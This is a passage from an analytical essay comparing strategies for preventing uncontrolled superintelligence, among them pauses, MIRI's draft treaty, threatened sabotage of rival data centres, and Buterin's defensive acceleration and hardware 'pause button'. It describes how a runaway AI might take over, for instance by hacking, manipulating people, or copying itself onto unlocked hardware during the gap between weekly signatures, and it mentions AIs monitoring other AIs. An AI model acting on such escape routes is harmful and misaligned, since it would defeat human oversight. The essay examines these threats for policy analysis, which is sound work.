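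Inspectors can make this protection last longer by lowering the limit, but they then have to monitor smaller and smaller machines. A rule that at first covers a few hundred data centers could later cover universities and offices, and eventually people's homes.

### What the time is for

Supporters of a pivotal act want time to solve alignment and to decide what kind of future to aim for. Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen want governments to agree to slow AI down. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that they would spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so". They hope this would also give governments time to make policy and to prevent mass unemployment and extreme concentrations of power.

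In *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin wants the time used to build defenses against specific ways an AI might take over the world. People need better cybersecurity in case it hacks computers, better protection from disease in case it releases an engineered plague, and better ways of judging information in case it tries to manipulate them. He thinks a year or two could make a large difference, because a year of work in "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacency.

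That seems plausible for writing software, but less so for work that takes a fixed amount of time, such as following patients in a drug trial or watching how a new institution behaves under stress. People would also have to believe there is an emergency to increase their effort a hundredfold, and a pause that prevents any visible danger may make that harder to believe.

Suppose the necessary work has a 10% chance of succeeding each year. A two-year pause then has a 19% chance of being long enough, and a ten-year pause has a 65% chance. If people work hard enough to raise the yearly chance to 30%, even a two-year pause has a 51% chance.

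If the work isn't finished in time, the options depend on the plan. A group that has carried out a pivotal act already has the power to keep its rivals stopped, but doing so would extend its own rule. The countries enforcing a hardware pause would have to agree to renew it, while cheaper training made it less effective. People working on Forethought's tools have no pause to extend. If their tool is late, they have to cope with the danger without it, unless an earlier tool has already helped people agree to slow down.

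### Whether a temporary stop avoids the requirement

Even a temporary stop to AI development requires stopping others, though nobody has to control development forever. While the stop lasts, it has to be about as thorough as a permanent one, because somebody could ignore a two-year pause and build an uncontrolled superintelligence in the tenth month.

Stopping others for two years is still much easier than stopping them forever. Countries may accept inspections for two years that they would never accept permanently, and inspectors have less time to abuse their power. These advantages depend on people believing that the stop will end. If the stop has to continue until the work is finished, and the work has a 10% chance of succeeding each year, there is about a one in eight chance that the stop will still be in force after twenty years.

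What happens when a pause ends depends on what people have achieved by then. If they have found an alignment method so cheap that every builder adopts it, or defenses that reliably contain an uncontrolled superintelligence, they no longer have to stop anyone. If they have built a friendly superintelligence that prevents others from building hostile ones, those others must still be stopped, but an AI now does it. If they have achieved nothing, the pause has only postponed the problem, and rivals might restart with far more hardware. At the growth rate Epoch AI reports, chip factories that kept running through a two-year pause would be selling about six times as much computing power per quarter by the end.

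Buterin's plan is therefore temporary only if the defenses eventually work well enough without the restrictions. If he is right about laptops, the defenses will have to work when millions of people own a machine that can run a dangerous AI. Once the weights are public, stopping all of those people from running it would require monitoring their computers, which is the kind of control he designed his plan to avoid.

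## What each plan does to rivals who refuse

How much control a plan involves depends largely on how it treats a company or country that won't cooperate. The mildest option is to protect oneself and leave the rival alone, and the harshest is to disable its AI project by force. The table lists six options, ordered by how much force they use.

| Treatment | Who has to stop, and what | Who enforces it | Do they agree to it? | Does the enforcer follow the same rule? |
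|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting oneself | Nobody | Nobody | No need | There is no rule |
| Withholding technology | Foreign buyers lose access to chips or models | The seller's government | No | No |
| Liability and licensing | Developers in one country pay for harm or wait for approval | Courts and regulators | Only through their legislature | Probably not, since governments tend to exempt their militaries |
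| Verified agreement | All signers stop large training runs | Inspectors and the leading signers | Yes, when they sign | Yes |
| Threatened sabotage | Every major power holds back from a bid for dominance | Its rivals | No | Yes, if others can sabotage it too |
| Disabling rivals outright | Every other project shuts down | One lab or state | No | No |

Ranking these treatments by how much AI work they forbid would change the order. An international halt would forbid far more than threatened sabotage does, but most of the countries bound by it would have agreed to it.

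### Leaving rivals alone or cutting them off

Most of Buterin's examples and nearly all of Forethought's tools belong in the first row. A hospital that filters its air and secures its computers does nothing to the people who might release a virus or hack it, and it doesn't need their agreement.

Governments withhold technology mainly through export controls. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that they treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a license that names each buyer, and inspectors would check that the chips stayed where they belonged. Software inside a chip could also estimate the chip's location from signal delays and disable it if it crossed a forbidden border. The paper aims these controls mainly at terrorists and small hostile states.

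Controls on a major power are harder to enforce. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of both parties in Congress pushed that month for stricter controls on chip sales to China. One worry was Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company accused of helping to supply China with restricted chips. A country can also respond to controls by making its own chips. Hendrycks and colleagues write that China's yearly investment in its chip industry already matches the whole CHIPS Act, the main US subsidy program for chip factories. Export controls may slow such a rival, but it never agreed to stop and has good reason to catch up.

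### Laws for a country's own developers

A government has much more power over companies on its own territory. It can make them liable for the damage their AI does, which leaves them free to take the risk, or it can require them to get permission first. Liability doesn't work for a catastrophe that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to sue.

In early December 2026, the United States still relied heavily on promises from AI companies. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord that the heads of the leading companies signed with President Trump in September as voluntary. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress that would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous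 ones. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company could release an advanced model. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, which matters because California may act first. *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* (Wiblin) describes recommendations from the state's governor that would allow emergency shutdowns and limit how much computing power a company can devote to AI research done by AIs.

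A license that applies only at release would come too late for an AI that escapes during testing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally. But he rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would outlaw superintelligence permanently, but it would stop only developers within reach of American law, not their Chinese competitors.

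### Winning first and setting terms afterward

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed a plan for dealing with China. As Buterin summarizes it in *d/acc: one year later*, the United States should race to a decisive advantage and then essentially force China to sign a limit on how many AI machines it may run.

China would consent to this plan under duress, as a defeated country consents to a peace treaty. The plan is structured much like a pivotal act, except that a government acts instead of a lab and the rival signs an agreement. Buterin thinks it could combine the flaws of a race with those of centralized power.

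Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a rival would do nothing while it lost the race. They imagine a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence in the American desert. Satellites could easily spot it, and many of its top researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. China would have to expect that the United States would either control its superintelligence and dominate China, or lose control of it and endanger everybody. The plan therefore gives China a reason to attack early, before the American advantage becomes decisive.

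Hendrycks and colleagues also expect such a race to make leaders reckless. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials afraid of losing an AI race would accept a chance of losing control of 10% or more, which is over 30,000 times Compton's limit.

### Threatening to sabotage rivals

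Hendrycks and colleagues propose to make use of this fear. If every major power expects its rivals to wreck any attempt at dominance, none of them has much reason to try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to strike first because the other would strike back. They believe that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, with no need for a treaty. A state that wanted to stop a rival's project could go through five stages:

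1. Spies read the developer's internal messages and learn what it is building.
2. Hackers or blackmailed insiders secretly damage the training run, so that chips keep failing or the finished AI performs poorly.
3. Open cyberattacks hit the data center's cooling system or power supply.
4. Physical attacks destroy the data center or the power plant that serves it.
5. The conflict spreads to many data centers, or to threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

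Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing a form of deterrence, not calling for attacks, and they think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. But they don't expect the standoff to last without effort. They say each power should make clear what it would attack and in what order, and build its data centers far from cities. Powers should also agree not to fortify those data centers, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defenses. Fear of sabotage could persuade them to accept inspections too. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that richer and friendlier powers would eventually develop superintelligence slowly, under joint supervision.

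This plan works only if a state finds a dangerous project in time. The plan's proponents reply that spying is easy, because a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. That is stronger evidence that states can find projects than that they can find them quickly. In one of the proponents' examples, AIs that do AI research speed up progress tenfold. If a rival took three months to notice such a project, confirm its suspicions and act, the project would have made two and a half years of progress by then.

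The powers would also need to agree on what counts as a bid for dominance. Wiblin cites evidence that AIs might be able to do essentially all the work of developing their successors as early as the summer of 2027. Companies are approaching that point gradually, handing AIs one research task after another, so it is hard to say which step a foreign government should treat as an attack on its security.

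A state would also lose much less from sabotage than from nuclear retaliation. Suppose winning the race is worth ten times what a state loses if somebody wrecks its project. Trying is then worthwhile unless the chance that rivals stop it is above 10/11, or about 91%. If the gain from winning only equaled the loss from a wrecked project, a 50% chance of being stopped would be enough to deter the state. Rivals can increase the loss from failure by threatening targets besides data centers, but this makes a wider war more likely.

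Hendrycks and colleagues respond to the danger of escalation by proposing that states be open about what they are prepared to do, and rely on cyberattacks that leave few traces and cause little diplomatic trouble. It would be hard to do both, because a developer that mistakes sabotage for an ordinary hardware fault will try again. Once everyone knows that rivals sabotage chips, an ordinary fault may also look like an attack.

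The historical record on sabotage is mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues model covert sabotage on Stuxnet, the software that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to strike back with. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program but didn't. This suggests that threats of sabotage may restrain weaker countries better than the two that lead in AI. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that a rival's superintelligence would be a far greater threat than a rival's first bomb, and that answer seems right if leaders believe the threat is that great.

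### MIRI's draft treaty

Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium on AI because, they say, militaries want the capabilities it would ban, and states will break a treaty without inspectors or a threat of force. MIRI's draft agreement includes both inspections and a threat of force. Scher and colleagues begin the draft with the central claim of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president. The book argues that building superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding would lead to human extinction, and it also calls for an international halt.

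The draft bans any AI training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a developer needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no permission. The draft exempts some uses, such as medicine and self-driving cars.

A limit on hardware makes the limit on training enforceable. Within 120 days, every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (a type of Nvidia chip) would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so small unmonitored clusters are of little use for breaking the ban. But a hundred hidden chips would reach 10²⁴ in about four months, and Scher and colleagues admit that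 smaller clusters than that may be quite difficult to find.

They set the limit below the level at which they expect models trained with 2025 methods to be dangerous. To keep the limit below that level, they would also ban research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips. Governments would interview people who used to do such research and keep track of where they worked. The halt would therefore restrain individual scientists as well as companies, including many scientists who had never trained a large model.

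The United States and China would be the first members of the council that governs the treaty, and each could veto its decisions. Other countries could suggest amendments, but the council could adopt its own without their approval. Surprise inspections of suspected sites would require the council's unanimous agreement, so either country could block one on its own territory. Scher and colleagues also expect each to watch the other with its own intelligence services.

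Countries that refused to sign would lose access to AI chips and to the machines that make them. If one of them seemed to be working toward superintelligence, members would normally start with measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. These actions would have to be necessary and proportionate, and end once the threat was gone. Members could not use them to take territory or change a government. Members would have to explain their actions publicly, and the council would review them afterward.

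Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter, although lawyers dispute how far that article allows a country to strike first. The draft also has members promise not to retaliate against a justified action, but a country that never signed has not promised this and could still retaliate.

A member could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. If it later tried to build superintelligence, other members could still attack the project. So a country can choose whether to join, but it doesn't gain the right to build superintelligence by staying out or leaving.

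### What the pivotal act's supporters kept

MIRI once relied on a single project's AGI, but its draft treaty relies on a coalition of governments with inspectors, sanctions and ordinary weapons. Under the treaty, nobody has to align a powerful AI first or get ahead of other developers, and the shutdown comes before anyone builds a dangerous AI instead of after. Putting governments in charge also answers much of Critch's objection to forcible shutdowns, which was mainly about AI labs planning them.

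The treaty still requires stopping every other project, and it also stops the leader's, which a pivotal act would allow to continue. Scher and colleagues write that a successful attempt to build superintelligence, by anyone anywhere, "cannot be allowed to happen even once". They still claim that nobody may build superintelligence and that somebody must halt those who refuse, but they have dropped the idea of one developer halting them with AI.

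### Whether equal treatment makes a difference

Buterin objects that export controls rest on the philosophy "we trust our side, but not the other side". If limits are necessary, he would rather limit everyone equally. His objection is partly about fairness, but it also matters for safety, because a country's developers can have good intentions and still be unable to control a superintelligence.

Suppose an American project and a Chinese one each have an independent 10% chance of producing an uncontrolled superintelligence. The chance that at least one does is 19%. Stopping only the Chinese project reduces this to 10%, or to 5% if the Americans use the extra time to halve their own risk. If both are stopped, somebody could still cheat by running a secret project. If there is a 20% chance of a successful secret project, and a 30% chance that such a project loses control because it is rushed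 and has few safety staff, the remaining risk is 6%.

With these invented numbers, restraining both sides equally is slightly worse than restraining only the rival if the leader is careful, but better if the leader carries on as before. The result depends on how well inspectors catch cheating and whether the leader slows down. Whether a rival cheats also depends on how it is treated, since a country has less reason to race in secret if it can see its competitor stopping than if its competitor withholds chips and keeps building.

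The same rules can still affect countries differently. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their halt, the United States would lose its technological lead. China would lose the chance to overtake the United States, and a country with no AI industry would give up little at first but might never be allowed to build one.

Militaries are a harder problem. Buterin thinks they are the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster and expects governments to exempt them from safety laws. This is one reason he designed his hardware pause so that nobody could approve one machine without approving all of them. Scher and colleagues would give foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive facilities. They think this would make the treaty easier to accept, but admit it could hurt the treaty if countries saw it as unfair.

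### Whether consent removes coercion

If all but five countries signed such a treaty, the signers would need to use force against at most five. But the threat of force would still apply to every country, much as the threat of arrest applies to people who don't intend to break the law. Some signers would have joined because they wanted chips or feared sanctions, and all of them would know that force could be used against them if they left and resumed work.

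That is still a large improvement on burning all the world's GPUs. A country could read the rules in advance, stay safe by following them, and keep using the AI it already had. A pivotal act like burning the GPUs would hit careful and reckless users alike, without their consent.

Which countries stay out of a treaty matters more than how many do. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea left it and built them despite sanctions. The world has so far survived these four failures, but MIRI's treaty would have to avoid even one.

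Military strikes might well stop a small country with a single large data center. Strikes on Russia, which has thousands of nuclear warheads, could start a nuclear war. If China refused to sign, the coalition would lack one of its two founders, and the United States would again have to choose between export controls, sabotage and a race.

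## Whether defensive acceleration works without stopping anyone

If people could protect themselves whatever their rivals built, it would matter much less whether China signed a treaty. An air filter, for example, removes a virus from a room whether it came from a terrorist, a careless laboratory or a bat. In *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin says he wants technology that keeps people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". He makes a good case for this approach against many threats, but he has never quite claimed that it covers superintelligence, and since 2025 he has proposed a way to switch off most of the world's AI hardware.

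### Protections that work whoever is in charge

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin divides defense into four areas: physical, biological, cyber and information.

For physical defense, he thinks people pay too little attention to infrastructure that keeps working after an attack. Most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains, so a town that can grow food and generate power would lose far fewer people. Ukraine stayed online partly through Starlink, a satellite network that needs little equipment on the ground. An attacker gains almost nothing from technology like this. But it limits the damage from an attack without preventing one, so it helps less against an enemy who attacks repeatedly than against one who attacks once.

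In biology, he wants clean air to prevent much of a virus's spread before anyone has identified it. He imagines an outbreak in 2042, when buildings already filter their air heavily. A pocket device detects the new virus from a single breath. About 60% of people put on a mask when the device beeps and stay home if they test positive, and the outbreak is over in two months.

Filtering and rules could together stop a virus like the first strain of Covid, whose carriers each infected about three others. If filtering halves the spread and the 60% who follow the rules infect nobody, each carrier infects an average of 3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 others, and the outbreak shrinks. The same measures would stop any virus whose carriers normally infect fewer than five people each. Measles carriers each infect 12 to 18 people, so with 60% still following the rules, the filters would have to cut its spread by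 roughly 80% to 86%.

Attackers are still faster than defenders. Buterin noted in 2023 that a person could design a genetic sequence, order it from a laboratory and receive it within five days. He hopes defenders could make a vaccine locally within a month of a pandemic starting. If cases double every three days, they grow about a thousandfold in that month. If cleaner air stretches the doubling time to six days, they grow about 32-fold. Air filters also work against several engineered viruses at once, while each virus would need a new vaccine.

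For computers, one of his examples is the secure chip inside many phones. It runs its own small operating system, so a hacker who takes over the rest of the phone still can't get at what the chip protects. People can check a small system more thoroughly than a large one. Sometimes they can prove mathematically that a program does what its specification requires (formal verification), so that even a very clever attacker has no flaw to find in what the proof covers.

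Defenders may well win the contest over software in the long run, but they weren't winning it in 2026. By November, open-source maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. According to the Hindustan Times' *What exactly are the AI chiefs suddenly so worried about?*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AIs could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked machines. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

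Information defense is harder because people disagree about who the attacker is. Buterin is a fan of Community Notes, the crowd-written corrections on X, which favor notes that win approval from people who usually disagree. In simplified form, the system models each rating of a note as

rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's quality + (rater's leaning × note's leaning)

and publishes notes whose quality score is high. If only one political side likes a note, the last term accounts for its good ratings and its quality score stays low. No editor decides what is true, so a government or company has no editor to put pressure on.

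Fake accounts could still defeat the system by posing as both sides. Buterin proposes zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove one fact without revealing anything else. A user could prove that they hold a passport no other account has used, without revealing whose it is, so a thousand fake accounts would need a thousand passports. But an AI could also persuade people one at a time in private conversations, where nobody else can see the claim or attach a note. This defense is probably the weakest of the four against a very capable AI.

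Defensive acceleration also needs funding. Buterin concedes that avoiding central control undercuts many ordinary business models, and that the leading projects in most d/acc fields are proprietary. Under his latest remedy, "deep funding", jurors answer narrow questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. Competing AI models then estimate the remaining answers, and the combination of models that best fits the jurors' answers determines where the money goes. This might get money to obscure software that other projects depend on, whose maintainers had the backlog in 2026.

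### Why he expects easy defense to favor freedom

Buterin's case for defense is also political. Besides Switzerland, he cites Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, where mountains helped people stay outside the reach of states. On the open Eurasian steppe, invasion was easy and free government was rare. Islands do well because they are easier for traders to reach than for armies. He argues that where attack is easy, people either fight until the strongest rules or accept a protector who never leaves.

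He adds that groups are bad at deciding together whom to punish, a problem that good defenses ease by leaving fewer people to punish. He once advised Gitcoin Grants, a funding scheme in which small donors help decide how a shared pool of money is divided. Some of the top earners were Twitter influencers whom part of the community disliked. At his suggestion, the next round let people pay to *reduce* a project's funding, and many people hated it. He concludes that communities are much better at deciding whom to support than whom to penalize, which is why even democratic organizations often leave penalties to a central board.

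The geographical evidence is thin, since North Korea is mostly mountains and Denmark is flat. Mountains can protect a dictator from foreign armies as well as they protect a free people. It probably matters more whether ordinary people can use the defense or only the state can. Most of the technologies Buterin favors, such as air filters, do well by that standard because a household can own them, unlike a missile shield.

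### The exception for superintelligence

Nielsen (2023) wrote in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that Buterin's essay combines many ideas that people often think are in tension. These ideas are harder to reconcile when Buterin discusses superintelligence. He writes that "someone is going to create a superintelligent AI eventually" unless a world government can detect and stop every small group working on its own GPUs. Such an AI could think a thousand times faster than people, and he doubts that any number of humans using tools with their hands could match it. He also recommends settling other planets as a form of defense, but warns that "even Mars may not be safe" from a hostile superintelligence.

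He therefore agrees with supporters of a pivotal act that ordinary defenses would fail and that stopping everyone would take enormous power. He doesn't want anyone to have that power, so he looks for a way for humans to keep up.

A friendly superintelligence wouldn't satisfy him either. When he asked people which fictional future with superintelligence they would want to live in, they most often chose Iain Banks's Culture novels, but he thinks the humans in them are little more than pets. He also doesn't expect humans to stay in charge by giving orders, as they do in *Star Trek*. He asks readers to put themselves in the AI's position by imagining that they are the legal slave of an eight-year-old, and to consider whether they could talk the child into signing a paper that frees them.

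Buterin's alternative is to merge with the machines, starting with quite ordinary steps. Many AI image generators take one instruction and do the rest alone, but he would prefer something like an AI version of Photoshop, where artist and AI revise a picture together. The next step is a direct connection between brain and computer, which could cut the delay between them from seconds to milliseconds. Biological improvements to the brain would come later, perhaps followed by uploading, after which protecting someone's life would mostly mean keeping backups.

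Keeping a person involved in each decision should make an AI less likely to carry out a plan nobody wanted. The path also gives developers something profitable to build, which he thinks will persuade more of them than telling them to stop.

But a brain implant doesn't make the brain think any faster. In the half second or so that a person needs for a simple decision, an AI running at a thousand times human speed gets through more than eight minutes' worth of human thinking. Buterin argues that in any competition, civilizations where humans accept a lesser role will outperform those where humans insist on control. By the same reasoning, an AI with no human part to wait for would outperform a human merged with AI, at least until uploading is possible. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours, suspected that merging was a "vain hope".

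Merging with AI doesn't stop anyone, but it has to happen before someone builds an independent superintelligence. Brain surgery is likely to advance more slowly than software, so this plan probably also requires delaying superintelligence.

### Slowing the bad as well as speeding the good

Buterin admits that his first essay had no strategy for slowing dangerous work beyond "vague appeals" not to build risky forms of superintelligence. He accepted his critics' point that short timelines also call for restraint, then asked in 2025 what regulation he would support if the risk were high and superintelligence were possibly five years away.

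Buterin worried about rules that fit only the technology of the day. SB-1047, a California bill from 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. By the end of that year, DeepSeek had spent $6 million to train V3, which he considered as good as the best models. Developers were also shifting their spending from training models to running them, which a rule based on training cost doesn't cover.

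His milder proposal is liability for the damage an AI does. He likes making users liable because they decide how to use an AI, and liability would give them a reason to choose one that follows their instructions over one that acts on its own. Since many users couldn't pay for a catastrophe, he would extend liability to the companies that build models or offer them as a service. His most original idea is to make the owners of equipment liable if an AI hijacks it to do catastrophic harm, which would give every hospital, bank and laboratory a reason to secure its machines.

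That incentive is weakest for the largest harms. Suppose a laboratory has $20 million in assets and faces a 1% chance that an AI hijacks its equipment and does $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, but the laboratory can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $200,000. It would not spend $1 million on security even if that eliminated the danger. Compulsory insurance would close part of the gap. Buterin concedes that liability doesn't reach militaries.

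### How the hardware pause would work

If liability turned out to be too weak, Buterin would add a "soft pause button" for industrial AI hardware. It would work in five steps:

1. Manufacturers put a trusted chip, which acts as a lock, into new industrial AI hardware. Consumer devices don't get one.
2. Once a week, three major international bodies each issue a digital signature. At least one of the three has no military ties.
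3. The chip checks for all three signatures. If any is missing, the hardware stops.
4. The signatures don't name a device, so one set works for every machine. The signers can't keep a favored army's data center running while everyone else's is off.
5. In an emergency, a signer withholds its signature. Buterin's goal is to cut the world's compute by 90–99% for one to two years.

As an extra safeguard, the chips could require proof that the signatures are on a public blockchain, which would stop signers from secretly passing them to a friend. Buterin accepts that some compute will keep running. To shut down that compute too, governments would have to put kill switches in people's laptops and force small countries to comply.

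The locks have to be in place before the emergency. If all industrial AI chips sold from today had a lock, and the world's total computing power kept doubling every nine months, unlocked chips would still provide 10% of that power after two and a half years and 1% after five. So a government that wants the option of a pause in 2029 has to start about now.

Because the hardware needs all three signatures, it is easy to stop, including by accident. Say each signer fails to sign 0.1% of the time, perhaps because of a technical fault or a budget dispute. A year requires 3 × 52 = 156 signatures, and the chance that at least one is missing is

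1 − 0.999¹⁵⁶ ≈ 14%.

Most of the world's AI would shut down every six or seven years because somebody missed a deadline. A few days' grace would prevent many of these shutdowns. If any two signatures were enough to keep the AI running, the yearly chance of an accidental shutdown would drop to about one in 6,000, but two bodies would then have to agree to stop a dangerous AI. If each body independently has a 70% chance of recognizing a real emergency, there is a 97% chance that at least one does, but only a 78% chance that at least two do.

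The design doesn't limit how long a pause lasts, either. Restarting takes all three signatures, so one body could keep the hardware off for ten years, or threaten to do so to get something else it wants. Buterin has since suggested agreeing on the triggers in advance. Srugim's *הקריאה למאסק וצוקרברג* lists a global pandemic, a sharp rise in unemployment from automation and signs that people are losing control of AI. Development would continue until one of these occurred. That would make an arbitrary stop harder to justify, but people would still argue about what counts as a sign of losing control.

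### How much time a pause would buy

During a pause, researchers can keep finding ways to do more with less hardware. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the time it takes better algorithms to make up for a cut in compute is

years = ln(size of the cut) / ln(6).

That gives about 1.3 years for a tenfold (90%) cut and 2.6 years for a hundredfold (99%) cut. By the end of a two-year pause, algorithms would be 36 times as efficient, so developers could do 3.6 times as much as before the pause with a tenfold cut, but only about a third as much with a hundredfold cut.

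These figures probably understate the delay, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms. If the pause slowed algorithmic gains to threefold a year, it would take 2.1 years to make up for the tenfold cut and 4.2 years for the hundredfold one.

Buterin's second use is to weaken an AI that is already fighting humans. He thinks cutting compute by 10 to 100 times could easily decide whether a runaway superintelligence wins a fast-paced battle. Several years of algorithmic progress matter less in that case, but the weekly schedule matters more, because if the signers decide to stop just after issuing a signature, the AI keeps all its hardware for almost seven days. It could use that time to copy itself onto machines without locks. Daily signatures would shorten the delay but create seven times as many chances for an accidental stop.

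### Whether the pause needs an army

A user on X called the plan naive because pausing that much of the world's compute would take military enforcement, which the user was sure would never happen. Coinlive reports that Buterin agreed the task is daunting, but thought it less difficult than other pauses because the hardware enforces it. He argued that the important decisions come before the dangerous period, and that a cheater would have to make new hardware, which takes months of preparation, instead of secretly flipping a few switches.

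This is a good answer for countries that buy all their chips abroad. But China makes some of its own and could decline to install the locks, so somebody would have to persuade or force it to install them. A determined owner might also bypass the lock, since the machine is in the owner's building.

A single holdout could do a lot of harm. Suppose one country has 5% of the world's compute and no locks, and a pause cuts everyone else's compute by 99%. The world's total falls by 94%, which is within Buterin's target. But the holdout now has 84% of the compute still running, so if it was the most careless developer, the pause has put it in the lead.

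The extra months of warning are still useful because other countries could use them to negotiate or impose sanctions. If those efforts fail, the countries must choose between force and acceptance, as they would under MIRI's treaty. Buterin's design makes force less likely to be necessary, but it still requires stopping others.

The politics have also become stranger since he proposed it. The Week's *Will we heed warnings and slow AI down?* reports that in September 2026 the heads of the largest American AI companies backed a slowdown, and Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark called for a mandatory "kill switch" in all AI software. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would "melt" its own GPUs if that were necessary to keep humanity alive. President Trump dismissed such calls as a conspiracy that would benefit only China, and China gave no sign of slowing down. A kill switch in software would be easier to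 remove than one in hardware, since anyone with a copy of the program can edit it.

### A pause button or fewer data centers

In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to building large AI data centers. Buterin replied on X that it would be better to prepare the ability to cut 90–99% of computing power at a critical moment than to just slow down now (ChainCatcher, *Vitalik responds to the controversy over the suspension of AI center construction*, 2025). He also wanted rules to distinguish the largest clusters from consumer hardware.

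A bill that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the next year would impose an immediate federal moratorium on AI data centers. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sanders's Senate office, Ocasio-Cortez mentions electric bills and surveillance as well as existential harm. The bill would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries that lack laws against AI's dangers, which could slow construction abroad. It would leave existing machines running, whereas a pause button would let growth continue but could shut down nearly all machines worldwide.

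By November 2026, Buterin was more sympathetic to the opponents of data centers. On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, and a "yes" vote on 28 of them was a vote to limit building. In a November 8 post on X, quoted in *Crypto Bubble Check* (Frances, 2026), he wrote that slower growth in computing power "seems quite net good". He expected better algorithms to let today's data centers do in four years, and probably sooner, what larger ones could do in two. He thought even this short delay would be valuable for strengthening cyber and biological defenses.

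"Probably sooner" looks right. If computing power doubles every nine months, it grows a little over sixfold in two years. At Ho and colleagues' rate, better algorithms would make up for the missing hardware in about one more year, so today's data centers would need about three years instead of four.

Limiting the supply of industrial AI hardware would delay AGI more than local bans on data centers. Buterin thinks that blocking data centers in densely populated areas would barely change when AGI arrives. But he estimates that restricting hardware could leave the world with 100 to 10,000 times less computing power than if chips had kept improving, according to Coinlive. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, they would take between 2.6 and 5.1 years to make up for that. The limit would require the cooperation of every country that makes advanced chips, or pressure on those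 that refuse.

### Which threats defense could handle alone

Defense has the best chance against people who use AI to do familiar kinds of harm. Clean air and fast vaccines could make most engineered airborne viruses manageable, and well-built software could keep out criminals whose tools are no better than the defenders'. Nobody would have to stop AI projects for this to work if the defenses were ready in time, but they aren't ready yet. Even for these threats, Buterin, the leading advocate of defense, would welcome some restraint while the work continues. He wrote in a November 2026 post that "we need all the time we can get to better harden the world".

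An uncontrolled AI that is no more capable than the AIs defending against it is a harder case. Buterin's cyber, biological and information defenses could hold as long as the capability gap stayed small. But the uncontrolled AI could attack all three at once, or try an attack that none of them covers.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak hopes to keep that gap in the defenders' favor by using AI to monitor and control other AIs, so that aligned ones stay ahead and misaligned ones never become capable enough to endanger the world. The blogger thezvi objects in *Being Against Handoverism* that this would require a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. Such a cap would have to restrict developers who don't want it.

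None of Buterin's defenses would be enough against an uncontrolled superintelligence far ahead of everyone, and he doesn't claim they would be. Somebody would have to keep one from being built until people had either merged with AI or found a defense that nobody has yet described.

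## Whether tools for existential security work without stopping anyone

AI might help people find a defense against uncontrolled superintelligence, or help governments agree to delay superintelligence until somebody does. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security*, by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, calls for more people to speed up tools that could do either. It says people can often do this unilaterally, while delaying a dangerous capability may need consensus. But a tool that one team can build alone may still achieve nothing unless somebody else holds back, and several of the tools it proposes are meant to make holding back easier.

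### The tools and four ways to speed them up

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt chose tools that help people see a danger coming, agree on a response or carry it out.

The tools for seeing danger include forecasting systems, fact-checkers and AI that helps with philosophy. Philosophy is included because of the worry that humanity could make a moral mistake too subtle for anyone to notice, or that a superintelligence with poor philosophical foundations could go badly wrong.

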